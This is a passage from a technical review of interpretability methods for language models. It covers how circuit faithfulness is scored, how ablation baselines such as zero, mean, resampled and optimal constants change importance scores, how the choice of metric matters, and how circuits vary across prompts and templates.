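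Overlap with a hand-made circuit doesn't prove that a circuit is good. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-made IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. It lacked connections that those components needed.

### The MIB benchmark

A more useful comparison is to test the circuits themselves. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a common test for this, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One of its two tracks ranks methods for locating circuits, on IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Everything outside the circuit takes its value from a fixed corrupted prompt, and faithfulness is

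$$f(C) = \frac{M(C) - M(\varnothing)}{M(\text{full model}) - M(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit's logit difference equals the full model's. To avoid favouring one cut-off, the benchmark evaluates ten circuit sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the units, and summarises the curve in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\, dk$$

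The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when circuits do the task better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is 0 when circuits of every size behave just like the model. Mueller and colleagues separate the two because earlier work had used "faithfulness" for both doing the task well and behaving like the model.

Attribution methods and mask optimisation did best in the benchmark's original comparison, which included edge-by-edge activation patching, EAP, EAP-IG, information flow routes and a mask method called uniform gradient sampling. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) later tested RelP on the benchmark's Llama 3.1 tasks, measured by CMD, and concluded that it works well for scoring edges. The largest improvement came in September 2026, when Arora and colleagues reported that edge-level MAttr ranked first on the official leaderboard,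 averaging 5.6 on the hidden test set against 1.95 for the runner-up.

A set of circuits that matched the model exactly at every size would have a CPR of 1. To average 5.6, circuits must separate the right answer from the wrong one several times more strongly than the full model does, presumably because they leave out components that weaken this separation in the full model. The same circuits would have a CMD of at least 4.6, so they are poor copies of the model's behaviour. This is partly because Arora and colleagues train MAttr to maximise the logit difference averaged over uniformly drawn circuit sizes, which is very nearly CPR up to scaling. The result shows that optimising a set of units jointly can achieve far more of a chosen effect than scoring them one by one, but not that the model normally relies on the top-ranked units.

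Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR because very high faithfulness at some sizes can average out poor faithfulness at others. CPR also gives more weight to large circuits. Although the ten sizes are clustered at the small end, the range from 50% to 100% of the units makes up half the area, while all circuits of up to 1% together make up less than a hundredth, so a method could fail completely at small sizes with almost no effect on its score. Even a random ordering scores about 0.25, just from the rise to full faithfulness as the last half of the network is restored.

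They therefore propose a second measure, compactness. For each circuit size, they compute the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one. They then average these shares over the *logarithm* of the size, so that going from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as going from 10% to 100%. They report that MAttr also does well on this measure. However, compactness depends only on which of the two answers has the higher logit, so a circuit can pass with a small fraction of the model's logit difference.

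## What a removed component is replaced with

An importance score measures how much better the network performs with a component's original value than with the baseline that replaces it. Changing the baseline can change a component's score, its rank and the size of the circuit, even if the network and prompts stay the same.

### The common baselines

Zero ablation, the simplest choice, deletes everything the component writes, including any part that is the same on every prompt. But a vector of zeros has no special meaning in most networks. Li and Subramani, who use zero ablation in their main experiments, call it arbitrary and repeat those experiments with means. Zero would be a neutral value if the network had been trained with dropout, which switches components off at random. However, Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that such training also encourages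 a network to spread the same work over many components, which makes localisation harder.

Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over some set of prompts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into the average and the variation around it,

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both $\mu$ and $\delta(x)$, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. The information in $\mu$ depends on which prompts are averaged. An average over IOI sentences still gives later components the information that a name comes next. An average over random web text would keep far less information, so mean ablation would be closer to zero ablation.

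Resampling replaces the component's value with its value on another prompt. If the experimenter draws that prompt independently, the replacement is unrelated to the current prompt but adds specific information about the other one. Patching from a paired corrupted prompt is more selective because it removes only what differs between the two runs. Li and Janson call this a partial ablation, because the corrupted prompt depends on the clean one and can contain useful information about it.

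Noise can be added to the model's input or substituted for a component's output. In a 2022 study of factual recall, Meng and colleagues added strong Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key words, which degrades the input of every later component. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) includes a test that replaces a head's output with random values that have the same mean and spread as the real ones.

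The last option is an optimised constant. Gradient descent searches for the one fixed value that harms the model's output least on the task.

### A component that outputs 5 or 3

Suppose a component outputs 5 on half of the prompts and 3 on the other half. The network passes this number straight to its output, where it is always right, and the loss is the squared distance from the right value. The baselines then give the same component these scores:

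| Baseline | Replacement | Loss when 5 is right | Loss when 3 is right | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 25 | 9 | 17 |
| Mean | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent resampling | 5 or 3, at random | 0 or 4 | 4 or 0 | 2 |
| Paired prompt with the other value | 3 for 5, 5 for 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance | Random, around 4 | 2 on average | 2 on average | 2 |
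| Optimal constant | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In this setting, replacing any component with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ gives an average loss of $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$ if the replacement is zero, $\sigma^2$ if it is the mean, and $2\sigma^2$ if it is an independently resampled value. Here $\mu^2$ is 16 and $\sigma^2$ is 1, so 16 of the 17 points of loss under zero ablation come from the constant part, which doesn't help the network tell one prompt from another.

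The ranking of components can also change. Take a second component that outputs 2 or −2 equally often. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 4, so it scores 4 under both zero and mean ablation. The first component therefore ranks above it under zero ablation (17 to 4) but below it under mean ablation (1 to 4). A third component that always outputs 10 would rank first under zero ablation, with a score of 100, but score 0 under all the other methods. A list of zero-ablation scores can therefore look sparse just because a few components have large constant outputs.

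Mean ablation can raise the loss more than resampling does. Suppose a component outputs 5 or −5 equally often and the rest of the network uses only the absolute value, so the correct answer is always 5. Mean ablation replaces the output with 0, a value the component never produces, and raises the loss by 25. Replacing the output with an independently resampled value or a constant 5 doesn't raise the loss.

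Zeroing a component can also make it look critical when it only cancels another component's constant output. Niels and Iván, two participants in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, describe a toy network in which one node does the whole task while two others always output +1 and −1. Zeroing either of these two ruins the answer, but zeroing both does no harm, and neither does resampling them.

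### What happens in trained networks

How much the baseline matters depends on the test. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the score for removing a circuit was 81% with zeros, 74% with means and 75% with resampled values. When only the circuit was kept and everything else was replaced, the same baselines gave 33%, 5% and 3%. Zero ablation scored highest in this second test because it also deleted components that work against the prediction, which could raise the correct answer's logit above its value in the intact model. Zero ablation can therefore raise a circuit's sufficiency score for reasons unrelated to the circuit.

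Rankings are sometimes stable across replacements. For factual recall in GPT-2 small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the first MLP block ranked highest whether components were replaced with zeros, means or values from another prompt. This is a fairly easy case because the block strongly affects GPT-2's output on any task. A harder test is whether ranking heads by single ablations places the IOI circuit's backup heads near the top. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports 0.60 with zeros, 0.69 with resampled values, 0.70 with Gaussian noise and 0.75 with means.

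Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits extracted from one group of inputs did slightly better on that group than on others, but this result depended on what replaced the removed components. The advantage was statistically significant in every model with resampled values and in none with means. With zeros it disappeared, and in two models it reversed. They attribute the advantage to the resampled activations rather than to any real specialisation of the circuits.

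With noise, the concern is instead that the network stops working in its usual way. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared adding noise to embeddings with replacing a key word with a similar one ("The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum"). Earlier work with noise had concluded that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in its early-middle MLP layers, with a clear peak around layer 16. With word replacement, the peak barely showed, and across settings it was two to five times higher under noise. However, on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, word replacement gave the sharper peak.

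Results on IOI give some evidence of what goes wrong with noise. The name mover heads normally put 58% of their attention on the right name. Word replacement keeps this pattern but switches the roles of the two names, whereas noise splits the attention between them, 26% and 21%. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' clean outputs recovers the whole logit difference after word replacement (1.04 on a scale where 1 is full recovery) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Noise also made head 0.10 look harmful, although it helps with the task.

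Which word is corrupted also matters. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the giver, patching missed most of the three name movers, but almost every technique they tried found all three when they corrupted the two names at their first mention.

### Six choices behind a faithfulness score

Miller and colleagues identify six choices involved in any ablation experiment on a circuit, one of which is the replacement value. They compared seven published studies and found that no two used the same combination. The table shows three of the seven: the IOI study's faithfulness test, the ACDC search algorithm, and Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak's circuit for completing the documentation ("docstring") of a Python function.

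| Choice | IOI | ACDC | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units of the graph | Heads | Heads and MLP blocks | Heads |
| Nodes, edges or whole paths | Nodes | Edges | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Mean | Value from a corrupted prompt | Value from a clean prompt |
| Token positions | Specific ones | All | All |
| Direction | Ablate in a clean run | Ablate in a clean run | Restore in a corrupted run |
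| Set | Everything outside the circuit | Everything outside the circuit | The circuit |

Miller and colleagues then retested the IOI circuit, whose 87% comes from ablating nodes at specific positions with means. They varied these three settings.

- Ablating edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores. At specific positions the median was well over 100%, which means that the isolated circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model does.
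- Resampled values gave lower scores than means. The difference was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges.
- Ablating at every position, and not only at the positions that the circuit leaves out, consistently lowered the score.

The result for edges is awkward because Wang's group described the circuit as connections at particular positions, so ablating all other edges is the test that best matches their hypothesis. Ablating nodes is more lenient in one respect, since it leaves intact some connections between the circuit's heads that the hypothesis excludes. Miller and colleagues argue that if Wang's group had found scores above 100% or below 0%, they would have had much less confidence in the circuit and might have settled on different edges.

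Edges do not always score higher, though. When Bayat Makou and colleagues zeroed whole source components in models with at least 410 million parameters, the circuits kept 35–90% accuracy, compared with at most 0.5% when they zeroed edges instead.

The original IOI study computed each mean from around seven prompts per sentence frame, and Miller and colleagues found that the faithfulness score rises steadily as more prompts are used. This is probably because a mean over a few sentences still reflects the particular names in them, so it acts partly like a resampled value. The score is also higher for sentences that name the giver first than for those that name the recipient first.

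Another detail is whether to average before or after taking percentages. The original study averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then divided:

$$100 \times \frac{\mathbb{E}[LD_{\text{circuit}}]}{\mathbb{E}[LD_{\text{model}}]} \qquad \text{or} \qquad 100 \times \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{LD_{\text{circuit}}}{LD_{\text{model}}}\right]$$

Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. The first formula gives 3.5/4.1, or 85%. The second averages 75% and 500%, giving 288%. On the real data, the second formula also gave substantially higher scores than the first.

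Averages can hide large differences between the percentages for single prompts. With the method held fixed, a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. Some of these probably result from division by a number close to zero, but even the middle half of the prompts spanned a range of up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on average, but not on many of the individual sentences. They want low variance to be a separate requirement, because otherwise a search for circuits can balance large overshoots against large undershoots.

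Two other circuits are just as sensitive. The docstring circuit did much better with means than with resampled values when the test ablated edges, and its score fell sharply when the test used the token positions its discoverers had specified. The other circuit, in Pythia 2.8B, recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model reduces its accuracy to about 33%, which is chance. Resampling gives 0% for both the fully ablated model and the circuit, because the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport and the model answers with that sport. The circuit's discoverers wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have the complete mechanism.

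### Whether the baseline defines the task

Miller and colleagues reject the conclusion that some of these methods are wrong and that better experiments will show which. Their best evidence is a network whose algorithm is known exactly. Tracr, a compiler that translates small programs into transformer weights, produced the network from a program called X-Proportion. The program reads a string of letters and outputs at each position the share of letters so far that are "x". For *y, x, z, x, w* it gives 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

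Only one attention head in the compiled model matters, and it reads from the input along a direct edge. The program uses only the token positions carried by this edge. Positions are the same in every string, so replacing the edge's value with one from another string changes nothing the program uses, and a resampling test leaves the edge out of the circuit. Replacing the value with zeros removes the positions, so the edge has to stay in. The two circuits differ, but each is correct for the baseline used.

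The ACDC study did not account for how the correct circuit depends on the replacement value. Its "ground truth" for X-Proportion was the circuit under zero ablation, but all three search algorithms used resampled values, and none fully recovered that circuit. When Miller and colleagues changed the target to the resampling circuit and made the algorithms work on edges, all three recovered it perfectly.

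They conclude that a set of prompts doesn't determine a best circuit, because the ablation helps define the task. If working out the positions is part of the task, the zero-ablation circuit is the right one; otherwise, the resampling circuit is. In the IOI case, the circuit must include the machinery for deciding that a name comes next under zero ablation, but not under mean ablation over IOI-like sentences. Mueller and colleagues similarly point out that if a corrupted prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the recipient over a random name, which is different from producing the recipient's name in the first place.

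One reply is that the choice of ablation isn't arbitrary, because a clearly stated question determines which ablation is right. A researcher would use zeros to find out what it takes to produce a behaviour from scratch, and would patch activations from one sentence into another to find out what handles the difference between them. This reply applies Miller's position more than it disputes it, and it requires researchers to state their question first.

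But it doesn't settle every case. To measure how the network performs when a component carries no information about the current prompt, one could average the component's values and run the network once with that average, or run it on many resampled values and average the results. The two methods give the same result if everything downstream is linear. In the example with 5 and −5, the measured effect is 25 with the first method and 0 with the second.

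Claims about sparsity therefore need to state the baseline used to judge a component idle. A component that writes the same necessary vector on every prompt counts as active under zero ablation but idle under mean ablation, which replaces the vector with itself.

### The case for optimal ablation

Li and Janson think that one baseline has a special status, at least for measuring importance. They start by asking how well the model could possibly do on the task without the component. Answering this requires replacing the component with a value that contains no information about the current input, which they call total ablation. Zero, mean and independently resampled values all qualify. If one total ablation hurts performance more than another, the extra harm can't be due to the missing information, because both remove it.

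Replacing a component's value can do more harm than deleting its information would, and some researchers call this extra harm spoofing. Suppose a classifier has two possible inputs with different answers, and only one component carries the information about which input it received. Deleting that information should leave the classifier at 50:50, for a KL divergence of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ from its original answer. Inserting the value from the other input makes it certain of the wrong answer, and the divergence is infinite. A replacement can also conflict with the outputs of other components and put later layers in states that never occurred in training.

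Optimal ablation chooses the constant that keeps this extra harm as small as possible:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x \mid n \leftarrow a),\, M(x)\big)\Big]$$

where $M(x)$ is now the model's full output on $x$ and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated output is from it. No total ablation can do better, and the proof takes one step. A random replacement that is independent of the input has an expected loss equal to an average over constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest term. If the rest of the network is linear and the loss is squared distance, $a^*$ is simply the mean.

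In GPT-2 small on IOI, the loss from optimally ablating the median head or MLP block was 11% of the loss from zero ablation, 18% of the loss from resampling and 33% of the loss from mean ablation. Li and Janson interpret this to mean that most of what the older methods measured was spoofing. Optimal ablation also ranked components most similarly to patching from paired prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling and 0.59 for zero ablation.

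Li and Janson also used a learned mask to search for the best IOI circuit with 1,000 edges under each baseline. The loss under optimal ablation was 32% lower than with values from paired prompts, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampled values. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the hand-made IOI circuit had a loss only 29% lower. Under the other baselines, even smaller circuits had losses 84–85% lower than the hand-made one. Because the hand-made circuit was based on a detailed understanding of the mechanism, Li and Janson take its poor results under the other baselines as a sign that those baselines penalise it unfairly.

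Changing only the baseline, from noise to an optimised constant, can turn a fairly flat profile of importance scores into one with a few clear peaks. One experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL removed the subject of the sentence using each baseline, then restored five attention layers at a time at the last token. The best group of layers recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, compared with 20.2% with noise. The groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant, compared with 7.0% with noise.

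There is a good deal to say against treating optimal ablation as the canonical choice. One problem is that its lower losses are partly built in. The theorem guarantees that any set of edges will do at least as well under optimal constants as under means or resampled values, so a smaller circuit at the same loss is to some extent a result of the definition. (The guarantee doesn't cover paired prompts, which makes the 32% the more informative figure.)

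The constants can also help the model perform the task, because they are trained on it. Ablating all heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small at a single position means fitting 18,432 numbers. Li and Janson acknowledge that this might bring out mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because a network with many dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. However, the IOI circuit has eight backup heads that contribute little until the name movers are removed.

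They also concede that there may be no neutral constant for a component that always writes something definite, and that they have no fully precise definition of importance from which to derive the method. The best constants depend on which other components are missing. Algorithms such as ACDC and EAP would therefore need new constants for every candidate circuit, so they can't use the method properly.

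In their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues tried a version that needs less compute, training the constants beforehand and then using them in EAP. On IOI in GPT-2 small, circuits found with corrupted prompts had a distance of 0.03 from the model's behaviour (0 is best), compared with 0.29 for means and 0.30 for optimal constants. But the benchmark's final test also ablates with corrupted prompts, which favours circuits found that way. In a model trained to contain a known circuit, scored on correctly identified edges, means (0.78) and optimal constants (0.77) did slightly better than corrupted prompts (0.73).

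Given the theorem, optimal ablation is the right tool for testing whether a component supplies information about the particular prompt that nothing else can make up for. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation to test what happens when a group of heads is switched off completely, and it treats a large effect only as evidence that the group is necessary under complete removal.

### The choice of metric

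A score also depends on the metric used to measure the change in the output. The three usual ones are the logit difference, the probability of the right answer, and the KL divergence from the full model's predictions.

Probability is a nonlinear function of the logits, so two heads can rank in opposite orders depending on whether their effects are measured in probability or logit difference. Suppose there are only two possible answers. On prompts where both are equally likely without the first head, that head raises the logit difference from 0 to 2 and the probability of the right answer from 50% to 88%. A second head acts on prompts where the right answer is already likely, and raises the logit difference from 4 to 7 and the probability from 98.2% to 99.9%. The second head has the larger effect on logit difference, but the first head's effect on probability is over twenty times as large.

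Probability also can't fall below zero, so it can miss components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its score was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. In their corrupted IOI prompts, the name that correctly completed the original prompt had a probability of 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03, and the threshold for detection was −0.027. The negative name mover 11.10 scored −0.022, so it wasn't detected. With logit difference, they detected both it and the other negative head. When the corrupted prompt had three unrelated names, the probability started at 0.0005, and they detected neither head using probability.

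The metric can affect where a computation seems to take place. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring MLP outputs at the last token of the subject with the effect at its middle tokens. The effect at the last token was 4.3 times as large when measured by probability, but 1.2 times as large when measured by logit difference.

They recommend the logit difference, mainly because it ignores components that raise the logits of all names equally. KL divergence counts these components because it measures any change in the model's predictions. KL is therefore better than the logit difference for reproducing everything the model does on these prompts, but worse for isolating the choice between names. Metrics that reward the right answer can also score a circuit above the full model. This can't happen with KL, because any departure from the full model's predictions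 increases the divergence.

How harmful a baseline appears also depends on the metric. In Li and Janson's two-input classifier, an uninformative constant gives the right answer a probability of 0.5. An independently resampled value makes the classifier always certain but right only half the time, so the right answer's probability also averages 0.5. The two baselines are equally harmful when measured by probability, but the KL divergence is 0.69 for the constant and infinite for the resampled value. KL's heavy penalty for confident mistakes may therefore explain some of the large gap between resampling and optimal ablation in GPT-2 small.

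## How scores change with the prompts

An importance score is an average over pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, so it depends on which prompts the researcher used, even when the network, scoring method and baseline stay the same.

The smallest change is to draw a new sample from the same source, such as another thousand IOI sentences with other names and objects. Any difference in the scores is sampling error, which shrinks with a larger sample. Rephrasing changes the sentence itself, for example from *Mary and John went to the store* to *Mary and John had a long argument*. A larger sample doesn't remove the difference in scores that this causes, because the network may process the two sentences differently.

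Scores can also change when a researcher keeps the same clean prompts but corrupts them differently. In *John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to*, replacing the second "Mary" with "John" reverses the answer, while replacing it with "Charles" leaves no name repeated. A component that only detects whether a name is repeated behaves the same on the original prompt and the "John" version, so it scores zero. With "Charles" its output changes, and it may score high. Scores also vary between prompts within a sample, and the average hides this.

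### Averaging over two templates

Most studies generate their prompts from several templates (fixed sentence frames filled with different words) and average the scores over all of them. Suppose three components have these scores on two templates:

| Component | Template 1 | Template 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

C has the highest average score, although it does not have the highest score on either template. A circuit limited to one component, chosen by average score, would contain C and omit each prompt's most important component.

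The ranking also depends on the mix of prompts, even when the network stays the same. If a share $w$ of the prompts comes from template 1, A's average score is $9w + (1 - w) = 1 + 8w$, while C's stays at 6. A overtakes C when more than 62.5% of the prompts use template 1, and B overtakes C when fewer than 37.5% do.

### How stable a circuit is when the prompts are resampled

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample and ask how large its error is. They used GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B (a Meta model with about a billion parameters) and its instruction-tuned version. Their tasks were IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than, in which a sentence like *The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17* should continue with a number above 32.

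The first experiment scored edges on single prompts, in GPT-2 small on IOI and Greater-Than. When every edge was patched on every prompt without gradient approximation, an edge's score often had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

The average score can still be fairly precise despite this much variation. The standard error of a mean over $n$ prompts is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so with a hundred prompts it is 5% of the mean in the first case and 10% in the second. But edges whose average scores lie within a few per cent of the cut-off can fall on either side of it from one sample of prompts to the next.

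To measure this effect, they used the bootstrap, which draws prompts at random from the original set with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. For each of 100 such samples, they ran EAP-IG and selected edges again, then compared the circuits in pairs. The mean Jaccard overlap was 0.56. The overlap was 0.79 for circuits from newly generated datasets and 0.80 for circuits from paraphrased prompts.

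It's odd that the mildest change gave the least stable circuits. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism survives rewording while specific edges fluctuate with sampling noise. But two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size, so sampling noise alone can't explain why fresh datasets did so much better. Something else probably differed between the experiments. For Llama 3.2 1B on IOI, the isolated circuit disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment but on only 15% with new datasets. (The paraphrase average also leaves out subject–verb agreement. On the five combinations of model and task that all three experiments cover, the overlaps average 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.)

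The paper tentatively proposes calling a circuit stable if its mean overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of the eight combinations of model and task it tests this way, only subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small passes, with an overlap of 1.00, and that circuit seems to consist of a single edge. A fixed threshold is also harder for small circuits to meet. Exchanging one edge in a six-edge circuit lowers the overlap to 5/7, or 0.71, while exchanging a hundred edges in a thousand-edge circuit lowers it only to 0.82.

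Many of the circuits in this study are very small, and some match the full model poorly. In the instruction-tuned Llama, the IOI circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Instability in circuits like these is weak evidence about how the network does the task. The GPT-2 small results on IOI are more informative, because those circuits disagreed with the model on only 11% of prompts and still had an overlap of just 0.67.

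### Prompts compared with settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and varied the settings. For each model and task, they compared up to seven or eight circuits with the most central one, which they call the median circuit.

The lowest overlap on Greater-Than came from the instruction-tuned Llama. Its median circuit has 28 edges and came from EAP-IG with scores summed over prompts and means as the baseline. Taking the median score over prompts and patching from corrupted prompts instead gave a circuit of 10 edges. The two circuits share 3 of the 35 edges that appear in either, a Jaccard overlap of 0.086. They disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts.

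The overlap is low partly because the circuits differ in size. Even if all ten edges had been among the 28, it would have been only 0.36. The choice of baseline seems to have mattered less than the way of averaging. Changing only the baseline gave 16 edges and an overlap of 0.571, or 16/28, so all 16 were in the larger circuit. Switching from sums to medians then replaced most of them.

The next table compares the effects of prompts with those of settings. The last two columns come from the six alternative settings that can be compared with the median circuit in each case.

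| Model and task | Bootstrap | New dataset | Paraphrase | Other settings, mean | Other settings, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, subject–verb agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.04 |

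Changing the settings alters the circuit about as much as bootstrapping the prompts does, and more than switching datasets or paraphrasing the prompts. If anything, the table understates the effect of settings, because it compares each circuit with the most central one rather than with all the others. Li and Subramani also held the prompts fixed when they compared EAP-IG with RelP, and the components the two methods found had an overlap of 0.23. Someone who reports a single circuit should therefore check other settings at least as carefully as other prompts.

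Corrupting a prompt with noise is partly a choice of prompt and partly a choice of setting, the strength of the noise. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues added noise to the embeddings at strengths from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between circuits was most erratic at about 0.2, so a circuit found with weak noise may not match one found with strong noise.

Still, the disagreements involve only a small part of the network. Varying all the settings at once for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small produced 330 circuits. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. About half of those 464 appeared in at least a tenth of the circuits, and a handful appeared in more than 80%. So the claim that a few edges score high holds loosely: the high-scoring edges came from the same 1.4% of edges each time, but which of them scored high depended on the settings.

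### Templates that use different edges

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the resampling problem to the scoring method. For two GPT-2 and two Pythia models on the same three tasks, they drew four subsamples of 1,000 from about 10,000 prompts per task and compared the resulting circuits in pairs at many circuit sizes. Circuits found with CEAP, which weights each gradient by how far the activation moves, overlapped more than those found with EAP-IG or about equally. The two methods' circuits were similarly faithful, so CEAP's stability did not come from always choosing the same irrelevant edges.

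They ran these comparisons separately for each template because another experiment had shown large differences between templates. In that experiment, they scored 1,000 prompts one by one and gave each prompt its own circuit, at a size where the average faithfulness was within 0.2 of perfect. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. On Greater-Than, most templates instead formed a continuum.

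(For IOI in GPT-2 small, even 6,000 edges, nearly a fifth of the total, did not bring the average within 0.2. A few extreme prompts may have inflated that average, for reasons explained below.)

Wu and colleagues conclude that the network uses redundant algorithms for what people regard as one task. They argue that because the number of possible templates is unlimited, a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, and nobody can be sure what effect intervening on a known circuit will have when the template is unfamiliar.

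One of their examples pairs *The senators like to watch television shows and* with *The teachers the parent*. The two prompts' circuits have 712 and 754 edges and an overlap of 0.126. On the second prompt, its own circuit makes the correct verb form more probable than the wrong one by 0.072, compared with 0.120 in the full model. The first prompt's circuit makes the wrong form more probable by 0.224. The second prompt's circuit works fairly well on the first prompt, where it makes the correct form more probable by 0.257, compared with 0.353 in the full model.

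Wu and colleagues take the negative lead to mean that the borrowed circuit pushes the output the wrong way. However, they don't report the lead on the corrupted prompt, *The teachers the parents*. A circuit with no edges would give that same lead, so if it is also around −0.22, the borrowed circuit has no effect.

The same two prompts suggest that some of the differences between templates arise because the templates require different steps. In *The teachers the parent*, the verb must agree with the last word, which is where the network makes its prediction. In the longer sentence, the verb must agree with the second word, so attention heads have to carry that noun's number forward to the end. Two templates can therefore need different edges even if the network has only one algorithm for each step. Overlap figures can't settle whether differing circuits compute different things.

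Wu and colleagues tested whether training could make a network use one circuit for all templates. They used models that Leo Gao and colleagues trained in 2025 on Python code, with most of the weights forced to zero. One task is to close a string with the right type of quotation mark, and the other is to continue correctly after `else` or `elif`. Wu and colleagues kept about 5.2% of the edges for each prompt and averaged the overlap between circuits from different templates.

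The fairest comparison is between an ordinary model and the sparse model closest to it in overall performance, which has 3.7 million nonzero weights out of 110 million. On quotation marks, the overlap was 0.37 in the ordinary model and 0.31 in the sparse one. On `else` and `elif`, it was 0.39 in both. Among the sparse models, going from 14.8 million nonzero weights to 0.9 million raised the overlap from 0.31 to 0.34 on quotation marks and from 0.36 to 0.45 on `else` and `elif`. But the overlap between circuits for different tasks rose too. A network with fewer connections may have to reuse them across tasks, so the increase is poor evidence that sparser models use one algorithm for all the templates.

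### Prompt families and token positions

All of these circuits depend on a corrupted prompt, so the differences between templates might come from the corruptions. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that this is the whole explanation. Its method, ACC++, traces the signals that cause attention heads to attend where they do, using one forward pass on the prompt and no patching or corrupted version. It produces one circuit per prompt, and Bayat Makou and colleagues report that the circuits for IOI prompts cluster into recurring families.

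ACC++ doesn't trace which earlier components caused an MLP block to write a signal, and the experimenters set the threshold for keeping a signal by rule of thumb for each model and dataset. The families therefore concern the routes that control attention, which are only part of the computation.

Prompts also differ in token position. Most automatic methods give a head one score for the whole sentence. If corrupting a head's output at the giver's name lowers the logit difference by 1 and corrupting it at the final word raises it by 1, the gradient estimate for the whole head is 0. A template that moves a word can also change the position where a head acts without changing the head's total score. The hand-made IOI circuit avoids both problems because it specifies positions. Bayat Makou and colleagues scored edges for the whole sequence when they compared circuits for rare and common words,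 and they leave open whether the network specialises by position.

### Extreme faithfulness scores on single prompts

Miller and colleagues had found that a circuit with good average faithfulness can score tens of thousands of per cent on individual prompts. Wu and colleagues argue that most of these extremes come from the definition of the score. Write $Q$ for the change in the metric when the input goes from corrupted to clean. Their measure of unfaithfulness is

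$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right|$$

When $Q_{\text{model}}$ is close to zero, even a small gap between the circuit and the model gives a large $U$.

Their data fit this explanation. They gave every prompt its own circuit, so averaging across prompts could not worsen any score. $U$ still reached about 20 on one subject–verb prompt, while most prompts from the same template scored well. $U$ was high on prompts where $Q_{\text{model}}$ was small, whereas the plain difference between circuit and model tended to be larger where $Q_{\text{model}}$ was large.

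A single prompt can also make a circuit look better than it is. On that same prompt, $U$ was 0.267 with 31 edges, then rose to around 80 as the circuit grew. A small circuit can match the model on one input by coincidence, so Wu and colleagues prefer to also record the worst value over all larger circuits.

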